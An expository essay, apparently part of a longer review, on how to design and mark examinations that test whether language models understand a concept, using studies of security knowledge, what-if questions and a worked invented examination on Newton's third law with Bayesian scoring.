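*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to benchmarks for language models. It asks benchmark makers to describe each design choice, justify it and support it with evidence. Liu and colleagues examined three well-known benchmarks and found that the makers had often not justified or tested their choices. They also cite a study of stereotyping benchmarks that found some questions contained true statements, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim, and a model does not show prejudice by preferring a true statement. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*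 (2025) recommends the method for ruling out other explanations of a score but calls it highly complex, which may be why few benchmark makers use it.

### Bloom's levels and 51 misconceptions

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) combined several educational methods in one examination. It gave five fairly small models 1,172 tasks covering all six of Bloom's levels. The models answered multiple-choice questions from websites and online courses (remembering) and found, exploited and repaired faults in code (understanding, applying and analysing). The models also wrote security reports on 26 web applications (evaluating) and did project assignments from a graduate course (creating).

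The researchers concluded that models do well at the lower levels and much worse at the higher ones, but this was not true of every model they tested. Llama 3.1 fit the pattern, scoring under 50 out of 100 on the security reports, while GPT-5-Mini averaged 93 on the reports and 8.7 out of 10 on the projects. GPT-5-Mini may have had an advantage on long reports because the researchers could not limit the length of its answers as they did for the other models.

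For each model, Siddiq and colleagues estimated a *knowledge boundary*, the highest level for which its scores at that level and all earlier ones stay above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, GPT-4o-Mini reached the fifth level at a low randomness setting and no level at a high one. Its combined scores for remembering, the first level, were about 0.80 and 0.78 when recalculated from the published figures, so a tiny difference on the multiple-choice questions determined whether its success at the next four levels counted.

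To find misconceptions, Siddiq and colleagues read the answers that scored 60% or less and grouped the recurring mistakes into 51 types. Some resemble students' mistakes, such as confusing authentication (checking who a user is) with authorisation (deciding what the user may do). Others seem less human, such as inventing a kind of attack called "Distributed XSS". They based this comparison on published studies and tested no students themselves. They also did not check whether a misconception predicted a model's answers to new questions, so some of the 51 types may be groups of similar-looking mistakes rather than misconceptions.

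The marking was another weakness. When two researchers separately marked the same samples of answers, their agreement was only 0.41 and 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They resolved their differences before dividing the remaining answers between them. The multiple-choice questions were also public, and the researchers accept that rewording them did not remove the risk of contamination.

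### What, why and what if

Barman, Caron and colleagues propose a single kind of test for people and machines in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). They treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees, and argue that teachers already judge it by what pupils can do, without inspecting what happens in their heads. Their test includes what-questions about facts, why-questions that require explanations, and what-if questions about how things would change in other circumstances. For a weight on a spring, a what-if question might be how the period of oscillation would change if the spring were stiffer, or what would happen if the spring broke.

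Barman and colleagues propose a framework but did not build or run a test. They leave open how high a score is enough, how to choose the prompts, and who can mark answers that no expert is sure of. They also assume that a candidate who can answer what-if questions can answer why-questions too. That may not hold for models, since some smaller models use grammar better than they judge it when asked. A candidate also may not have to reason to answer a what-if question, because some, such as the effect of a stiffer spring, are standard textbook exercises.

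Another suggestion is to test whether a machine can teach a student what it understands. The student takes a test, learns from the machine, then takes a second test with different questions. This improves on an earlier proposal by Krenn and colleagues, in which a referee tries to tell the teacher's explanations from the student's. A teacher and a student who were equally wrong could pass that earlier test.

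Two studies from 2026 carry out parts of such a programme. *The Illusion of What If* uses 220 what-if questions, about half of them scientific or technical, each with its own marking scheme because there is no single right answer. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to a full examination. Models read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of events in a world with different physics. In separate sessions, they infer the rules, rewrite them so that someone else could apply them, predict what happens in new situations, and check their own work for mistakes.

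In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so a cart stops as soon as nobody is pushing it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in this world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in "Decay World", which has invented rules in four areas. In Decay World, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got its size wrong because they reverted to real physics. When they reviewed their work, they reported no mistakes in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

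To pass a trial, a model had to pass each of the first three stages. A model with an independent 75% chance at each stage would pass all three only 42% of the time, so 6 out of 15 is compatible with fairly good work at each stage. Zhang separated the stages partly to prevent early mistakes from affecting later results. But each stage starts from the model's own earlier answer, so a wrong rule from the first stage can still make its predictions wrong.

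### An examination on Newton's third law

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a language model, Model M, understands Newton's third law, the principle that two objects exert equal and opposite forces on each other. The model, the questions and the results are all invented.

The examiner claims that Model M can use Newton's third law in situations it has not met. The claim gains support if the model answers that the forces are equal whichever object is heavier, faster or doing the pushing, and can work out what follows from that. It loses support if the model answers that the heavier object pushes harder, as many students do. It also loses support if the model calls *any* two forces equal. A model that does this would still get full marks on a test that asked only about pairs of forces that the law covers.

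| Part of the examination | Example | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 matched pairs (24 questions) | A tug pushes a pontoon, or a robot vacuum cleaner pushes a suitcase on wheels, and both objects speed up. Compare the forces they exert on each other. | The model knows the answer only in familiar settings. |
| 6 contrast questions | Compare the tug's push on the pontoon with the water's drag on the pontoon. | The model answers "equal" to everything. |
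| 3 changed-rule questions | Two skaters push off from each other in a world with a different third law. | The model repeats the usual results. |
| 1 statement and 6 uses | State the law. Then, in a new conversation, name the force that forms a pair with a book's weight. | The model can only recite the law. |
| A short viva | "Equal and opposite forces cancel, so the pontoon can't speed up." | The model accepts whatever the examiner suggests. |

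The questions in a matched pair have the same structure but differ in wording or setting, so if the model passes one and fails the other, the examiner should suspect that this difference caused the failure. In the contrast question, the push must be greater than the drag because the pontoon is speeding up. In the question about the book, the force paired with the book's weight under Newton's third law is the book's upward pull on the Earth. A candidate who knows only the phrase "equal and opposite" may choose the table's push on the book, which is wrong because it acts on the same object as the weight.

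For the changed-rule question, the examiner says that the heavier of two objects always receives twice as much force as the lighter one, and that force still equals mass times acceleration. Two skaters of 80 kg and 40 kg push off each other on smooth ice, and the lighter one receives 60 newtons. Under the new rule, the heavier one receives 120 newtons, and both accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared. A candidate who slipped back into real physics would give the heavier skater 60 newtons and an acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared. The examiner asks for a number because Zhang's models made this kind of mistake about the size of a change but hardly ever about its direction. Before this question, the examiner asks a simpler one to check that the candidate has followed the new rule.

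In multiple-choice questions, some of the wrong options come from students' misconceptions, such as the belief that the more active object pushes harder. Others come from a pilot in which several models answered in their own words. One such option might be that nobody can compare the forces without knowing the speeds, which is similar to GPT-5.2's mistake about the drone. The candidate can also write in a different answer.

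If the examiner misleadingly suggests in the viva that the two forces cancel on the pontoon, a good reply is that they cannot, because they act on different objects. In a separate copy of the conversation, the examiner gives the model a wrong answer to defend and then raises a correct objection. Together, the two exchanges test whether the model gives way only when it should.

The examiner asks every question 20 times with the same settings. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is on a question, but 20 runs of one question do not count as 20 different questions. The examiner also records the settings, including reasoning effort, because more reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Tufino and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 answered two questions in the Trento inventory more accurately at medium reasoning effort than at high.

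Two groups of students also take the examination. Interviewers have judged that the first group understands the law, so its results show whether the altered questions are fair. Teachers have drilled the second group in standard answers without explaining them, so its results give a rough pass rate for rote learners. Drilled students may be a poor guide to how a model that relies on recall would perform, so the examiner could also train a small model on standard statements and answers and give it the same examination.

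### Combining the answers

*A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design* (Mislevy, Almond and Lukas, 2004) stresses the role of probability in combining evidence from several tasks. In a simple case, Bayes' rule can do this. Suppose that on each question about two objects pushing on each other, 90% of candidates who understand Newton's third law pass, as do 30% of those who don't. One pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate understands the law by 3. If results on different questions are independent within each group, four passes multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

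Now suppose that one in five of the candidates without understanding always answers "equal" and so passes every one of these questions. The other four in five pass each question one time in eight by luck. The overall pass rate for candidates without understanding is still 30%, but about 20% of them now pass all four questions, compared with less than 1% if their results on the four questions were independent. Candidates who understand the law pass all four 66% of the time, so four passes multiply the odds that a candidate understands it by only 66 ÷ 20, or about 3.3.

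| Model M's result | Odds multiplied by | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one question | 3 | 75% |
| Passes four independent questions | 81 | 99% |
| Passes four questions that share a shortcut | 3.3 | 77% |
| Passes those four and one contrast question | 26 | 96% |

Passing three more questions that share the shortcut hardly raises the estimated probability that a candidate understands, but passing one contrast question raises it a great deal. Nearly all the candidates who passed the first four questions without understanding did so by answering "equal". If they pass the contrast question only 10% of the time, and candidates who understand pass it 80% of the time, passing it multiplies the odds of understanding by another factor of 8.

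Suppose the full examination gives these results:

| Correct answers | Model M | Students who understand | Drilled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, objects in contact (18 questions) | 97% | 90% | 30% |
| Matched pairs, objects attracting at a distance (6 questions) | 8% | 85% | 30% |
| Contrast questions | 91% | 80% | 12% |
| Changed-rule questions | 85% | 66% | 9% |
| Statement of the law | 100% | 96% | 94% |
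| Uses of the law | 93% | 84% | 20% |
| Vivas in which a right answer survived the misleading suggestion | 90% | 80% | 25% |

Model M averages 81% on the 40 written questions, close to the 85% average of students who understand the law. But it almost always fails the questions about objects that attract each other without touching, which most of those students get right. In its answers, a planet pulls its moon harder than the moon pulls back, and a magnet pulls a nail harder than the nail pulls the magnet. The model makes the same error on both questions in each pair, even when they are reworded. Careless slips would not produce this pattern.

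The six failures probably have a single cause, so multiplying the odds down six times would repeat the mistake of counting four shared passes as independent. The simple division into candidates who understand and candidates who do not no longer fits either. Model M seems to have a version of the law that works only for contact. More correct answers about tugs and suitcases would not change that, so the examiner should narrow the claim. The conclusion might read:

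> Model M, version 2.1, took this examination in English, with text only, at its default settings, without tools and with one attempt per run. On questions it is unlikely to have seen, it used Newton's third law correctly and consistently for two objects in contact. It could distinguish the two forces in the law from two forces acting on one object, work out what would follow if the law were changed, and usually defend a right answer against a misleading objection. It did not apply the law to objects that attract at a distance. These results do not cover diagrams, systems of three or more objects, or other versions and settings of the model.

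Model M scored 97% on the contact questions and the students scored 90%, but nobody has shown that a given score means the same level of understanding in both, so the conclusion does not rank the model against the students.

### The cost of such an examination

Running the 40 questions 20 times produces 800 answers. If an expert needs three minutes to read each one, two independent markers would spend a total of 80 hours on one concept and one version of one model. Writing the questions, holding the vivas and interviewing the students would take more time. A developer may replace the model within months, and examining a whole mechanics course would mean covering many concepts.

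The questions also lose their value once they are public. Tufino and colleagues print the drone question in their paper and plan to release the models' responses, which describe the pictures and the physics in detail, so that others can check the results. An examiner can instead publish a few samples and keep the rest private, but then outsiders can't check the results. Templates can easily supply new names and numbers, but a model may still learn how to handle the template.

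Markers have to know the subject well enough to recognise a right answer with a bad reason. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tests whether language models can do this with pupils' short explanations of their mathematics answers. It separates the mark for the answer from the mark for the method, and allows a third verdict when the explanation is too brief to judge. Only 61 of the 3,702 responses in its test set combined a right answer with flawed reasoning. If a marker caught 55 of these but also wrongly flagged 5% of the roughly 2,200 responses that were right in both respects, about 110 of its 165 flags would be mistaken, and a person would have to check every flag.

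Using another model as the marker would save most of the experts' time. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) applies evidence-centred design to the instructions for a model that marks essays, which should at least make clear what to look for. But clear instructions do not guarantee accurate marks. Zhang found that model markers reliable in one imaginary world were not necessarily reliable in another. He used two markers and called in a person when they disagreed too often, but this misses mistakes that both markers make.

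A marker's consistency doesn't guarantee that its marks are correct either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something to a specification and then judge whether it met that specification. In a medical test, the models whose judgments more often matched their own output also tended to repeat more of the errors that physicians had identified. This is only a correlation across ten models in one field, but it is a good reason to have experts mark a sample of answers to every type of question, including some with planted mistakes. If the marker for Model M also made the error that a planet pulls its moon harder than the moon pulls back, it would mark those answers correct, and the examiner would not learn that the claim needed narrowing.
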